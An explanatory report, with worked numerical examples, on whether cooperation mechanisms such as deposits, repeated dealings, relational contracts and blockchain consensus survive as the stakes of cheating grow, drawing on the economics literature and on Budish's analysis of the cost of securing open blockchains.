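# Do cooperation mechanisms that hold at low stakes collapse as stakes grow?

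## What it means for cooperation to hold as stakes grow

A cooperation mechanism is an arrangement that gives parties who do not fully trust one another a reason to keep their word. Examples include deposits, reputations, voting schemes and automated contracts. Most of them work because a party stands to lose more by cheating than it could gain, and that can stop being true as the stakes grow.

If people forfeit a deposit of 100 when an inspector catches them cheating, and the inspector catches half of all cheats, the expected loss from cheating is 50. Cheats keep their gains even if caught, so someone who could gain 40 stays honest, while someone who could gain 60 cheats. The deposit and the inspector are the same in both cases, so years of honest dealing at 40 are weak evidence about what will happen at 60.

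### The incentive constraint

Write $g$ for the gain from defection, meaning what a party gets by cheating over and above what it gets by cooperating. Write $p$ for the probability of detection and $D$ for the deposit. Cheating does not pay as long as

$$g \le pD$$

This incentive constraint requires the expected loss from cheating to be at least as large as the gain. In the example, the right-hand side is 50.

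The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this assumption, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, and explaining their behavior requires no special psychology. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the version used here, except that they use a fine instead of the example's deposit.

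Their simplifying assumptions matter once the stakes grow. They start with a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome. A smaller fine is enough to deter a risk-averse offender, who dislikes the gamble itself. They also assume that the gain can't be used to pay the fine, which is why the cheat in the example keeps the money. If a cheat who was caught lost the gain as well as the deposit, a gain of 60 would be worth only 30 on average, and the same deposit would deter cheating until the gain reached 100, the same effect as doubling the deposit.

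A fine also cannot exceed what the offender owns. Better inspection raises $p$, but only up to 1, and even then a party with 100 to lose will cheat to gain 101. Polinsky and Shavell turn to prison when fines reach this limit. Prison requires outside enforcement, meaning punishment by a body that the cheating parties do not control, such as a court. Many of the mechanisms relevant to this report try to work without outside enforcement.

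People also keep promises out of conscience or habit, which the constraint does not account for. It marks the point where incentives alone stop being enough to make people keep their promises.

### Three ways for stakes to grow

"Stakes" means how much can be won or lost in an interaction. This definition doesn't specify which payoffs are growing, and whether cooperation holds depends on which ones are.

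If every payoff in the example grows tenfold, the gain is 400, the deposit 1,000 and the expected loss 500. The constraint still holds by the same proportion, as it would for any common factor, because the factor appears on both sides and cancels. This is a special case of a standard result in game theory. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) explains that multiplying all payoffs by one positive number gives the same game in different units, with the same best replies and equilibria. But the result concerns utilities, and money is only a proxy for those. It predicts unchanged behaviour from an agent that cares only about the stated payoffs and ignores how large the numbers look. A person with savings of 1,000 may well not treat a deposit of 1,000 as ten deposits of 100. The result also doesn't apply unless someone provides the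 additional 900 for the deposit.

In that different case, only the gain from defection grows. The deposit stays at 100 while the goods it secures become more valuable. The constraint holds when the gain is 40, is exactly balanced at 50 and fails above that. To deter a gain of 400 with the same inspector, the deposit would have to rise to 800. Anyone who sets a deposit once and never raises it gets closer to this failure as the business behind it expands.

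Finally, stakes can grow when one guarantee comes to protect more things at once. Suppose the deposit of 100 backs two separate promises, each worth 40 to break. Either promise is safe on its own, since 40 is less than the expected loss of 50. But a party that breaks both gains 80 and can lose only one deposit. Even if the inspector checks each promise independently, raising the chance of at least one detection to 75%, the expected loss is 75, which is still less than the gain. This problem is easier to miss because neither promise has become more valuable to break, so an auditor who assessed them one at a time would pass both.

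### The prisoner's dilemma

In the deposit example, only one party can cheat. Most research on cooperation uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both parties are tempted to cheat. In the usual story, police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can confess or keep silent. Each is better off confessing, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both keep silent than if both confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation first ran the game in 1950, having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of the prisoners.

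The payoffs below come from *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), an experiment on AI agents. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

The four numbers have conventional names: the temptation to defect on a cooperator (10), the reward for mutual cooperation (6), the punishment for mutual defection (2) and the sucker's payoff (0). Any game with the payoffs in that order is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 4 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 2 more against a defector, so a self-interested player defects in a single game with a stranger. Larger stakes cannot undermine cooperation between such players, who already defect at low stakes, but they matter once a cooperation mechanism is in place.

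If every payoff in the table is multiplied by ten, the gain from defecting on a cooperator is 40, as in the opening example. The deposit of 100, with its 50% chance of detection, lowers a defector's expected payoff by 50. Against a cooperator, defecting then brings an expected 50 and cooperating brings 60; against a defector, defecting brings an expected –30 and cooperating brings 0. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does.

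If the temptation alone then rises from 100 to 120, defecting on a cooperator brings 70, more than the 60 from mutual cooperation. The deposit no longer deters players from cheating a cooperator, but it still deters them from cheating a defector, because cooperation remains the better reply. Raising the temptation above 120 further complicates an experiment. Leaving the deposit aside, two players who took turns exploiting each other would then earn more than two who always cooperated, so it becomes less obvious what "cooperation" should mean.

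### Commitment devices and consensus protocols

A deposit is a commitment device, meaning something that binds a party to a future action in a way others can rely on. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) divide these devices into "soft" ones, which change the incentives, and "hard" ones, which remove options, as an invading army does when it burns its boats. Penalties are soft, and so is a reputation, which Dafoe and colleagues describe as an asset a party puts up as collateral. The incentive constraint applies to soft devices but does not apply to a hard one, provided the option really is gone.

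Commitments can also be conditional. Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 6 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so the dilemma disappears whatever the scale of the payoffs. The remaining difficulty is making the commitment believable. A smart contract, a program that moves money automatically when set conditions are met, could do this without a court, but it needs a record of ownership that nobody can secretly alter.

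A consensus protocol is a set of rules by which many computers agree on one shared record, even though some of them may cheat. The protocol maintains the ledger that records deposits and contracts, but it does not make traders deliver what they promised. A deposit held in a smart contract therefore depends on two incentive constraints. The trader must not gain by breaking the contract, and the record-keepers must not gain by rewriting the ledger. Even if the first constraint holds by a wide margin, the whole deposit can still be lost if the second fails.

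### Blockchains

A company that copies a database across its own servers also uses a consensus protocol, and its main worry is how many servers might fail at once. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) explains why an open network is harder. Nobody knows who the participants are, they come and go, and one of them can pose as thousands. Counting one vote per name would give control to whoever invents the most names, so open protocols count votes by some costly resource. Their security then needs both a computing argument and an economic one. The rules must work while cheats hold less than a certain share of the resource, and acquiring more than that share must cost too much to be worth it.

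Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper behind the first cryptocurrency, proposed computing work as the resource. Participants gather transactions into blocks. Each block contains a hash of the previous block, which is a short code computed from that block's contents, so changing any old entry alters every later hash. Participants who are paid to help maintain the record are generally called validators, and in Bitcoin they are called miners. Miners compete to add the next block by guessing numbers until the block's hash begins with enough zeros. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, gives the example of a block from January 2024 whose hash had 19 leading zeros, which happens about once in 75 billion trillion guesses. A valid block is called "proof of work" because the number is very hard to find but trivial to check. When two versions of the chain compete, the one with more work behind it counts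 as the true record.

That rule lets anyone who controls more than half of the computing power rewrite or block entries, by building a private version of the chain that eventually overtakes the public one. This is called a majority attack. Its classic use is double spending, in which the attacker pays a merchant, collects the goods, and then releases a longer chain that omits the payment. The attacker can reverse its own recent payments but can't take other people's coins or create new ones from nothing.

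Merchants can protect themselves against attackers with less than half the computing power by waiting for more blocks. Nakamoto calculated that waiting for five blocks keeps the risk below 0.1% if the attacker has 10% of the computing power. The merchant needs 24 blocks if the attacker has 30%, and 340 if the attacker has 45%. If the attacker has half, no wait is long enough. For that case, Nakamoto relied on what is in effect an incentive constraint, arguing that an attacker with so much power ought to earn more by mining honestly than by fraud. Budish disputes how widely this applies, arguing that the cost of security has to rise in proportion to the value of an attack.

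Proof of stake replaces computing work with money. Validators lock up deposits of the blockchain's own currency, and their votes count in proportion to their deposits. Ethereum, the most valuable cryptocurrency project after Bitcoin, switched to this method in September 2022. Because the protocol holds the deposits, it can confiscate them when there is proof of cheating, a penalty called slashing.

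Deposits of this kind can also become overstretched guarantees in a real market. "Restaking" services such as EigenLayer let validators pledge a deposit that already secures Ethereum to secure other services too, and *Preventing restaking centralization risks*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that any number of services can share the same stake. In the model of *Robust Restaking Networks* (2024), an attack is profitable when the total profit from corrupting a set of services exceeds the total stake of the validators who corrupt them. This matches the two-promises example when detection is certain. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) adds a safety margin by requiring deposits to exceed the possible profit by a set multiple. In a 2023 blog post, reported in Fortune's *EigenLayer is opening new doors for Ethereum* (2024), Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin,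 had already warned against using the network's consensus to guarantee anything beyond Ethereum's own rules.

Blockchains are a useful test of whether cooperation holds as stakes grow because they remove most of its usual supports. The participants are strangers, often anonymous, and the system is designed to work without courts. The stakes are also large. Bitcoin's miners have together earned an average of about $36 million a day in recent years, according to Budish. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, recommend blockchains as a testing ground for cooperation between AI agents for much the same reason. But actual blockchains operate in countries that have police, and most trading passes through exchanges, which are ordinary intermediaries that customers have to trust. Some of the safety of a chain that nobody has attacked may therefore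 come from the law, so a profitable attack is clearer evidence than the absence of one.

### Sudden collapse and gradual decline

A single party that only weighs gains and losses cooperates until the gain from cheating exceeds the expected loss. It behaves the same at a gain of 10 as at 49, then cheats at 51. Because its behavior doesn't change as the gain nears that threshold, an observer would have to know the gain, the deposit and the odds of detection to tell how close it is to cheating.

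Cooperation in a population can decline gradually even if each person switches abruptly from honesty to cheating, because gains vary from person to person, as Polinsky and Shavell assume. In a hypothetical group of a hundred traders, each has a deposit of 100, and their possible gains from cheating are spread evenly between 0 and 40. All of them are honest at first. If the gains double and the deposits stay the same, about 38 traders can gain more than 50 and start cheating. If the gains double again, about 69 cheat. Had all hundred started with a gain of exactly 40, they would all have started cheating after the first doubling. A falling average in an experiment could therefore mean that a few people have switched completely or that many cheat a little more often, and only data on individuals can distinguish the two.

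Shared guarantees make sudden failure more likely, because one successful majority attack corrupts the record for everyone. *Robust Restaking Networks* shows that one failure can also lead to another. Suppose three validators have each staked 100 on a service, corrupting it takes half of the total stake, and the prize is 120. Two validators would have to join in and would lose 200 between them, so the service is safe. If one of the three then loses its stake in an attack on another service, the total falls to 200 and each remaining validator holds half. Either one could now take 120 at a cost of 100, so an attack is profitable even though the prize has not changed.

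## Theory: repeated dealings between the same parties

A deposit deters cheating because a party that cheats forfeits something it already owns. Two parties who expect to deal with each other again have something to lose even without deposits, because each can refuse to do business with a partner who cheats. The value of that future business replaces the deposit in the incentive constraint and, unlike a fixed deposit, can grow with the stakes.

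### The condition for cooperation

Suppose two firms trade once a month. Each earns $t$ per round while both cooperate. A firm that cheats a cooperating partner earns $b$ in that round, and the partner responds by never cooperating again, so both earn 0 from then on.

How much this threat matters depends on the discount factor $d$, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. With $d = 0.9$, a payoff of 100 in the next round is worth 90 now. The discount factor can represent impatience or the chance that there will be a next round.

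A cheat gains $b - t$ immediately and gives up $t$ in every later round. The lost rounds are worth $dt + d^2t + d^3t + \dots$, which adds up to $dt/(1-d)$. Cooperation therefore holds if

$$b - t \le \frac{dt}{1-d}$$

Equivalently, $d$ must be at least $1 - t/b$. With $t = 1$ and $b = 3$, the firms need a discount factor of at least 2/3. If $b$ rises to 10 while $t$ stays at 1, they need at least 0.9, and if it rises to 100, at least 0.99. When $d$ is the chance of another round, the relationship lasts $1/(1-d)$ rounds on average, so this average must be at least $b/t$, or ten rounds when the temptation is ten times the ordinary payoff.

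The threat also has to be one that the victim would carry out. This one meets that condition because once each firm expects the other to cheat forever, its best reply is to cheat too.

As in the deposit example, multiplying every payoff by the same factor doesn't change the condition. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, for example, retaliation leaves each player with 2 per round. Measured from that level, $t$ is 4 and $b$ is 8, so cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 1/2 whether the players are paid in cents or in millions. In the model in Hua and Watson's *Starting small in project choice* (2022), a manager sets the size of a worker's project each period. The size multiplies both parties' earnings from cooperation and the worker's potential gain from betrayal, so it also cancels out of the condition for lasting cooperation.

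### A single large round

The size cancels only because future stakes grow along with the current one. Suppose one round is $k$ times the usual size and every later round is ordinary. The gain from defection is now $k(b - t)$, while the loss is still $dt/(1-d)$. With $d = 0.9$, $t = 1$ and $b = 3$, the gain is $2k$ and the loss is 9, so cooperation holds only if the round is at most 4.5 times the usual size. If $b$ is 10, the gain in an ordinary round already equals the loss of 9, so cooperation fails in any larger round.

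If the parties know in advance that a large round is coming, cooperation may also fail in the rounds before it. Suppose round 20 is too large for cooperation to hold, and cheating in it will end the relationship. Then neither party has any future cooperation to lose by cheating in round 19, so both cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to round 18 and every earlier round. The parties can prevent this by agreeing in advance to exempt round 20 from their arrangement and resume cooperating in round 21. A party that cheated in round 19 would then gain 2 but still lose 8.1, and the parties would give up one round of cooperation instead of all of them.

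Steady growth has the opposite effect from a single peak. If all payoffs rise by 5% each round, a discount factor of 0.9 works like one of 0.945, and the future lost by cheating is worth about 17 times the current round's $t$ instead of 9 times. If payoffs shrink by 5% each round, it is worth only about 6 times. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) notes that rising stakes can discipline impatient players for this reason. Cooperation in a business that has grown for years can therefore be quite safe while everyone expects more growth, then become unsafe when people start to think the business has peaked, even if that month's trade is no larger than the last.

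### Firms in a boom

Parties to real agreements have options between full cooperation and permanent hostility. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (working paper 1984, journal article 1986), Rotemberg and Saloner study firms that keep prices high by a tacit understanding. Customers would prefer that the understanding fail, but the firms face the same problem as any other parties trying to cooperate without a court to enforce their agreement.

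In the simplest version of the model, $N$ firms sell the same product at the same constant unit cost. Demand varies randomly between periods, and all the firms observe it before they set their prices. If each firm is earning a profit of $\pi$, a firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market and earns almost $N\pi$, a gain of about $(N-1)\pi$. The others respond by selling at cost forever, which leaves every firm with no profit. A firm gains more by defecting in a boom than in a slump, but the future profit it loses is the same in both, because current demand does not predict later demand.

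Above some level of demand, then, the firms can't sustain the monopoly price. Rotemberg and Saloner show that the firms can still sustain a lower one. The firms cut the price until each firm's profit is small enough that undercutting is no longer profitable, and the larger the boom, the lower the price has to be. At these prices no firm cheats, so punishment never takes place.

To put numbers on this, take five firms with a discount factor of 0.9. At the monopoly price each would earn 1 in an ordinary period and 4 in a boom, and one period in ten is a boom. Undercutting in a boom would bring a gain of 16. The future is worth at most 11.7, even if the firms could always charge the monopoly price, so that price must fail. Let $x$ be the highest boom profit they can sustain. It satisfies

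$$4x = 9(0.9 + 0.1x)$$

where the left side is the gain from undercutting and the right side is the value of future profits. The solution is about 2.6. Each firm gives up roughly a third of what the boom could have brought and still earns far more than in an ordinary period. A boom twice as large would not raise the 2.6, because the firms would have to lower the price further.

The outcome is much worse for the firms if they can choose only between the monopoly price and selling at cost. Rotemberg and Saloner find that the price then falls sharply once demand passes the cutoff. In the example, profit in a boom drops from 2.6 to zero. The value of future profits also falls, from about 10.5 to 8.1, which weakens the threat in ordinary periods too. With five firms, the agreement still holds in ordinary periods because undercutting gains only 4. With ten firms, undercutting would gain 9, and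 the agreement would fail in every period. So a large temptation can make cooperation break down partly or completely, depending on whether the parties can fall back on a less ambitious agreement.

Booms don't always make undercutting more tempting. If unit costs rise with output, a firm that undercuts may not want to serve the whole market, and in one of Rotemberg and Saloner's examples the sustainable price starts to climb again at very high levels of demand. When firms compete by choosing quantities instead of prices, some increases in demand make cheating less attractive. The result also depends on booms being temporary. If the firms knew that future demand would also be high, the threat of losing future profits might be enough to hold the monopoly price. Rotemberg and Saloner cite the railroad price wars of the 1880s, among other cases, as evidence for their theory.

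### Relational contracts

Employers and workers, or buyers and suppliers, often rely on promises that no court would enforce. Economists call these arrangements relational contracts. They last as long as both sides would rather keep their promises and continue the relationship than break them and end it. Halac (2012) explains that the value of the relationship limits the payments each side can credibly promise. If losing a worker would cost an employer 9, the worker can believe a promised bonus of 8 but should doubt one of 12.

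The best-known model, which Levin published in 2003, covers only limited ways of breaking the agreement. Budish points out that the employer always pays the fixed part of the salary and can withhold only the bonus, while the worker can withhold effort but cannot steal. In practice, the law rules out theft and nonpayment of the fixed salary. Budish adds that without this protection the two sides could sustain far less cooperation, because each would gain much more by breaking the agreement.

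The law reduces $b$. A cashier may handle 50 a day in a job whose future is worth 9 to them. The prospect of keeping the job is enough to make the cashier work hard, but it would not be enough to deter theft if stealing had no other consequences.

A good relationship or reputation can still protect something worth more than what is currently being spent to maintain it. Budish observes that people's trust in a brand isn't limited by what it spent on advertising in the last 24 hours. He argues that a blockchain secured by computing work, by contrast, is only as safe as the work going into it at that moment.

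### Parties that wait for the stakes to rise

Everyone in these models values the relationship at least a little. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers a person who must decide whether to trust someone who may be a friend or an enemy, with only the other party's actions to judge by. In one version, which Hua and Watson summarise, the other party supplies information and the stakes vary randomly each time. An enemy would like to mislead, but it can't do so for long once people know it is an enemy. It may therefore give accurate information when the stakes are small so that people believe it when they are large.

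A simplified example shows when waiting pays. Suppose an enemy can deceive its victim once, after which nobody will believe it. Deception is worth 1 in nine rounds out of ten and 10 in the remaining round, and the victim keeps trusting until the deception happens. If $V$ is the value of waiting for a large round, then

$$V = d(0.1 \times 10 + 0.9V)$$

With $d = 0.9$, $V$ is about 4.7, so the enemy cooperates in every small round. With $d = 0.5$, $V$ is about 0.9, so the enemy cheats at the first chance. Patience makes cooperation easier between parties who value the relationship, but it also makes a hostile party more dangerous.

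A record of cooperation helps identify a hostile party only to the extent that such a party would probably have cheated by then. Suppose that one stranger in ten is hostile and that every hostile stranger behaves well while the stakes are low. After a hundred honest small rounds, the chance of facing a hostile stranger is still one in ten, because a friendly one would have produced the same record. If half of the hostile strangers would have cheated by then, the chance would fall to about 5%.

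The victim benefits from the enemy's good conduct by receiving accurate information or useful services. Sobel takes this as a reason why people enter long-term arrangements without binding contracts. The harm comes later, when the enemy decides to exploit the reputation it has built.

### Starting small

One response to this problem is to control how the stakes grow. In another model by Sobel, a lender sets the size of each loan to a borrower who might be a friend or an enemy, and the loans increase gradually. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) develops the idea for partners who are unsure about each other and decide together how much to put at stake. "Good" partners could cooperate indefinitely if they could recognise one another. A "bad" partner gains so much from betrayal that no amount of future business can deter it.

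If partners start with very low stakes, an early betrayal does little harm, and those who remain can raise the stakes. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* shows that good partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic they are about each other at the start. A small enough first project is worth the risk even if nine in ten strangers are bad.

The stakes can't rise too quickly, though, or a bad partner will wait for them. Using Hua and Watson's manager and worker, suppose the project has size $s$ now and $s'$ next period. By betraying now, a bad worker gets $sb$. By cooperating once more and then betraying, the worker gets $st + ds'b$. Betraying now is at least as good if

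$$\frac{s'}{s} \le \frac{1 - t/b}{d}$$

With $t = 1$ and $d = 0.9$, a worker is bad if $b$ is above 10. A worker with $b = 20$ will betray now if the project grows by less than about 5.6% per period. At that rate, the project takes about 85 periods to become a hundred times larger. A worker with $b = 12$ will betray now only if growth is below about 1.9%, so the manager has to grow the project more slowly to expose workers who are only slightly too tempted.

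A slow plan is also hard to stick to. After several good periods, the manager may want to move straight to full-sized projects, because she has reason to think that many of the bad workers have already revealed themselves. Bad workers who expect this will behave well until it happens. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that the types of partner separate quickly. Watson's earlier model, which requires a plan that the partners would not later want to renegotiate, gives a different result. Hua and Watson let the manager revise the plan at any time and let bad workers vary in how tempted they are. They find that projects still start small and grow gradually to full size, and that cooperation is possible whatever the mix of workers.

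The initial stakes can also be too small. Andreoni and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma that two people play twice, with a fixed amount of money divided between the rounds. Some players will cooperate if they think the other player probably will. Moving some of the money to the second round makes first-round cooperation less risky and gives selfish players more reason to imitate the cooperative ones. But if almost all the money is in the second round, nearly anyone will cooperate in the first, so players learn nothing about each other from it.

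Starting small works only where the parties can control the stakes, so it doesn't help when an emergency suddenly makes one decision a hundred times more important. It also assumes that the temptation to cheat and the rewards of cooperation grow in proportion, so that a worker who would cheat at full size would also cheat at one-hundredth of it. If $b/t$ is instead 3 in small projects and 15 in large ones, a worker with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers to cooperate while the projects are small and to cheat once they are large. No amount of early testing would expose this worker, who does not yet intend to cheat.

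### What the models assume

All these results depend on how much a cheat expects to lose. The table uses the earlier example, with $t = 1$ and $b = 3$, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of the expected loss | Largest single round that cooperation survives |
|---|---|---|
| $d = 0.9$, permanent retaliation, cheating always noticed | 9 | 4.5 times the usual size |
| Retaliation lasts only ten rounds | 5.9 | 2.9 times |
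| The victim notices cheating half the time | 4.5 | 2.25 times |
| $d = 0.8$ | 4 | 2 times |
| $d = 0.99$ | 99 | 49.5 times |

Permanent retaliation is the harshest of these assumptions. Both sides would be better off if they resumed cooperating after a while, and a cheat who expects this has less to lose. Rotemberg and Saloner concede that endless punishment is unconvincing in an industry whose members change over time, so they use lower discount factors in their numerical examples.

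Cheating is also easier to hide than the basic model allows. A firm whose sales fall may not know whether a rival has secretly cut its price or customers have simply stopped buying. Rotemberg and Saloner contrast their model with one by Green and Porter, in which this uncertainty leads to price wars when demand is unexpectedly low, even though nobody has cheated. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose private information about a market is imperfect, so even honest ones are sometimes wrong. A dishonest adviser can therefore pass off a lie as an honest mistake and manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out, so it doesn't have to save its reputation for one large deception.

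Patience is hard for outsiders to observe and can change quickly. A firm close to bankruptcy has little reason to care about next year's orders, so its discount factor can fall from 0.99 to 0.8 while its prices and deliveries look the same. In the example, the largest round it can be trusted with then shrinks from almost fifty times the usual size to twice the usual size.

The parties also need to agree roughly on what their future dealings are worth. Halac studies relationships in which they have incomplete information about this. For example, a supplier that doesn't know its customer has found a replacement may extend credit that the customer has no reason to repay. Pessimism about the future can also end cooperation. Rotemberg and Saloner suggest that railroads that expected a price war later in the year had a reason to cut prices at once, since they no longer had much future profit to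 lose.

Like the deposit example, the models leave out conscience and use money as the measure of what people want. If extra money is worth less to people the more they have, larger stakes have two opposite effects. A prize of 1,000,000 may be worth less than ten times as much as a prize of 100,000, so the temptation grows more slowly than the sum. But someone who can retire on the 1,000,000 will care little about the future business they lose by taking it.

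## Theory: the cost of securing an open blockchain

Two firms that trade every month keep their promises because each would lose future profits by cheating. The miners who maintain an open blockchain such as Bitcoin have no such profits to lose, because anyone can join and newcomers keep arriving until mining earns only what it costs. The ordinary payoff $t$ in the condition for repeated dealings is therefore zero, so the threat of losing it doesn't deter miners from cheating.

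Budish uses three short equations, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025, to argue that an open blockchain is only as safe as the computing work going into it at any moment. The equations assume that an attacker faces no legal penalty and loses nothing from a market crash.

### Three equations

Suppose the network pays a reward $R$ for each block, a unit of computing power costs $c$ to run for the time one block takes, and miners run $N$ units in total. Each miner's chance of winning the next block equals its share of the computing power. If miners together spend less than the reward, mining is profitable and more of them join. If they spend more, some leave. Spending therefore settles where

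$$Nc = R$$

Bitcoin's reward has averaged about $250,000 per block in recent years. If a machine costs 10 cents to run for the ten minutes a block takes, about 2.5 million machines will be mining.

An attacker needs more computing power than all the honest miners combined. Say it brings $A$ times as much, with $A$ greater than 1, and the attack lasts as long as $T$ blocks normally take. If $g$ is again the gain from cheating, the attack does not pay as long as

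$$ANcT > g$$

The honest miners' spending, $Nc$, appears in both equations, because it is also the amount the attacker has to beat. Replacing it with $R$ gives

$$R > \frac{g}{AT}$$

The reward for each block, $R$, must exceed the gain from an attack, $g$, divided by the attack's cost measured in block rewards. Security is a flow cost, like rent, because users pay $R$ every ten minutes, through fees and newly issued coins, to deter an attack that would yield $g$ only once.

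### The base case

The divisor $AT$ depends on how long the attack takes. In Budish's base case, merchants follow the Bitcoin standard of waiting six blocks, or an hour, before they hand over the goods. The attacker spreads its fraudulent payments over another six blocks, so the attack takes at least 12 blocks.

An attacker with a bare majority needs much longer than that, because the private chain gains on the public one very slowly. With 51.2% of the total computing power, the attack takes about 57 blocks and costs 59 times what honest miners spend per block. With two-thirds of the power, it takes only 12.2 blocks and costs 24 times what they spend per block. The attack is cheapest with about 59% of the power, when $A$ is 1.43 and the attack takes 14 blocks on average. Multiplying these two numbers gives a cost of 20 times honest miners' spending per block, so the reward per block has to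 be at least one-twentieth, or 5%, of the gain from an attack.

There are about 52,560 blocks in a year, so the annual cost is more than 2,600 times the gain. The table shows how this cost falls as the attacker's payments and the merchants' waiting period together take longer.

| Gain from an attack | 2 hours (base case) | 6 hours | 1 day | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2.6 billion a year | $1.0 billion | $300 million | $48 million |
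| $1 billion | $2.6 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $300 billion | $48 billion |
| $40 billion | $105 trillion | $42 trillion | $12 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

The $105 trillion in the bottom row is about what the world produced in 2023. Waiting longer before accepting a payment makes the blockchain cheaper to secure, because an attacker has to keep its machines running longer, but few people want a payment that takes a week to clear.

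The gain may also grow with the length of the attack. Budish considers an attacker who can reverse payments equal to the network's average volume for as long as it keeps spending. If the attacker spends for an hour and merchants wait an hour, the reward must be 30% of payment volume. A one-day wait lowers this to 3.3%, roughly what credit cards cost. But if merchants wait an hour and the attacker can spend for a day, it rises to almost 80%.

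### Why the cost grows with the stakes

If the gain from an attack doubles, so does the reward needed to deter it, because the divisor $AT$ stays the same. Budish compares this to a bank that relies entirely on its own guards, without police or courts. To protect a thousand times as much money, the bank would need a thousand times as many guards on duty at all times. Encryption scales much better, since breaking a good cipher takes far more computation than using one.

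Whether a blockchain stays secure as stakes grow depends on which payoffs grow. Miners receive their reward in bitcoins, so if the price of a bitcoin rises tenfold, the dollar value of the reward and the gain from stealing a given number of coins both rise tenfold. The attack remains unprofitable by the same proportion, but the network costs ten times as much to run. If people use the network for larger payments while the price stays the same, only the gain from cheating grows. Budish criticises an earlier model by Chiu and Koeppl, in which blockchains become safer as they grow, because it assumes that the attacker would reverse a single payment of a fixed size however valuable the network became.

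Dividing the cost among more payments would make it more bearable. Bitcoin handles about 2,000 payments per block, so protection against a $1 billion attack costs $25,000 per payment. With a thousand times as many payments, which is roughly Visa's volume, it would cost $25. Budish considers this a promising response, but a busier network also gives an attacker more payments to reverse. If the gain from an attack rose a thousandfold too, protection would again cost $25,000 per payment. Users can also settle small payments elsewhere and record only the net totals on the blockchain, but then they need some other reason to trust the arrangement until the totals are recorded.

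*Larger-scale Nakamoto-style Blockchains Offer Better Security* (Hu, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about growth. Hu assumes that all validators have equal power and that an attacker corrupts each one independently, with a probability inversely proportional to the square root of their number. If the probability is 10% with 100 validators, it is 1% with 10,000. The attacker's expected share therefore falls as the network grows, but only because of this assumption about probability. The assumption may be reasonable for malware that infects computers at random, but not for an attacker who can buy computing power and will buy more when the prize is larger.

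Hu also assumes that attackers' computers take time to synchronise with one another. If they synchronise more slowly than honest miners' computers, the attackers may need more than half of the total computing power. The effect depends on how quickly the network produces blocks. Hu illustrates it with rates of 5 to 20 blocks per second, whereas Bitcoin produces one every 600 seconds. By Hu's formula, attackers who are one second slower than honest miners would need about 50.04% of Bitcoin's computing power instead of 50%. An attacker with all its machines in one place may not be slower.

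### The attacker's refund

The calculation so far leaves out the attacker's income. Once the attacker's chain becomes the official record, the attacker receives the rewards for the blocks in it. In the base case, the attack costs the equivalent of 20 block rewards, and the attacker mines about 20 blocks. Free entry makes the reward equal to the cost of mining a block, so the rewards cover the full cost of the attack.

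Budish proves that an attack has zero net cost if the attacker's computing is as cheap as everyone else's, the network does not make mining harder during the attack, and the currency keeps its value. Raising the mining reward would not help then, because the attacker's costs and rewards would rise by the same amount.

These conditions are unlikely to hold exactly. Suppose the attacker stands to gain $100 million, the reward is $250,000, and the currency loses 10% of its value when people learn of the attack. The attacker spends $5 million on computing and receives rewards worth $4.5 million after the currency falls. It also loses $10 million on the coins it has kept, leaving a net gain of $89.5 million. The fall in the currency costs the attacker far more than the computing does, so security depends heavily on what happens after the attack.

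### Machines that become worthless

In the base case, a reward of $250,000 deters attacks worth at most $5 million, even before subtracting the refund. Nobody had carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin when Budish wrote, although that level of protection seems low. One possible explanation is that Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that are useless for almost anything else, and general-purpose computers cannot compete with them. Budish estimates that all of Amazon's cloud computers together would provide about 0.05% of Bitcoin's computing power.

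An attacker therefore needs many of these chips, which become worthless if the attack destroys confidence in Bitcoin. This is a stock cost, meaning the loss of a whole asset, such as a deposit or a reputation.

Budish assumes that hardware accounts for 40% of the cost of mining, or $100,000 of each $250,000 reward. The chips become obsolete quickly and mining is risky, so he assumes their owners need a return of 50% a year, which is about 0.0008% per block. At that rate, hardware that earns $100,000 per block is worth $12.5 billion. An outsider who expected to lose that hardware would not attack for less than $12.5 billion.

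The reward now has to be only 0.002% of the gain from an attack, instead of 5%. Deterring an attack worth $100 billion would cost about $105 billion a year rather than $263 trillion, or about 2,500 times less. The cost still rises in proportion to the stakes.

For this to work, the attacker has to lose its capital. If that happens because the currency collapses, honest owners of coins and chips lose money too. The chips lose value faster than the currency because miners still have to pay for electricity. If hardware makes up 40% of mining costs, a permanent 20% fall in the currency halves the value of the chips, and a permanent 40% fall makes them worthless.

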